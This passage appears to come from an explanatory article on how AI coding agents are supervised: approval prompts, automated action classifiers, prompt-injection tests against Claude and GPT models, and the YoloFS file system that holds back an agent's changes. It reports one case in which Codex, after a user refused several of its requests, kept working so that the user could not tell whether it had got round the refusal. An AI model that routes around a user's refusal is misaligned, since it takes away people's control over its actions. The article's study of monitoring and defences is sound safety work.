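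In July, Trajectory Labs tested auto mode and Auto-review for Anthropic, running 72 scenarios with planted instructions ten times each. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. The main model accounts for most of this gap, since only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models without a classifier. Auto-review still reduced the success rate against the OpenAI model from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI has updated Auto-review since the test.

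A refusal can also fail to stop what the user objected to. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed refused several of Codex's requests while debugging. Codex then stopped asking but kept working, and the user couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusal. With Auto-review, OpenAI instructs Codex not to seek a refused outcome by other means. A user who disagrees with the reviewer can approve one retry of the exact action it refused, but the retry goes through review again.

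### Fewer prompts, or a person for the serious ones

Zhong and colleagues argue for asking people for approval less often while giving them more information. They built a file system, YoloFS, that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them and prompts the user in advance only for sensitive access, such as reading a secret key. On 112 simple file tasks, users had to step in 0.4 times per task with YoloFS, compared with 0.9 with Claude Code alone. In 11 further tasks, an ordinary-looking command secretly damaged files. Claude detected and reversed the damage in eight, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes at the end.

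Reviewing the result avoids having to guess what a command will do, but it works only for changes the user's own computer can hold back. YoloFS can't undo a deletion on a remote notes server or recall an email, so those actions need either a check beforehand or a server with its own recycle bin.

Cutting the number of prompts may not make people more careful with those that remain. In Yan's study, the model that screened actions reduced the prompts from 18 to 10 and still passed on all seven actions the participant hadn't requested. These participants blocked slightly fewer of the seven than people who saw every prompt. A short session can't show whether the reduction would help after months of use.

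Fuller prompts help more but take more effort. People who used the consequence prompts tested by Hossain and colleagues rated their workload at 43.0 on a standard questionnaire, compared with 27.3 for a short prompt. Few people would accept that much effort dozens of times a day.

The case for keeping human approval rests on the actions where a mistake would do the most harm. Anthropic partly accepts this case. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and it advises users of Claude in Chrome to watch closely when a task involves money, important files or messages sent in their name. The classifier also goes wrong most often when a request is vague, and the user knows what they meant.

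The results from the 1,053 testers are a weaker objection to this than they look. The testers had to approve every command, and only one among many routine ones was dangerous, so the experiment doesn't show how they would respond if a prompt appeared only before something serious.

Someone or something would still have to pick out the serious actions, which is difficult because they are rare. Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous and the classifier makes errors at the rates Anthropic published for the early version. For every dangerous action it caught, it would flag almost 50 harmless ones. If each flag led to a prompt, the user would see very few prompts but would still be right to approve about 98% of them, and could fall back into the habit of clicking "Allow".

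Choosing which actions need human review based on their type avoids some of these errors. A host could require a person to approve every permanent deletion or payment, regardless of the classifier's output. The host would then need to identify which tools delete data or make payments, and for an outside server that information usually comes from the developer's label.
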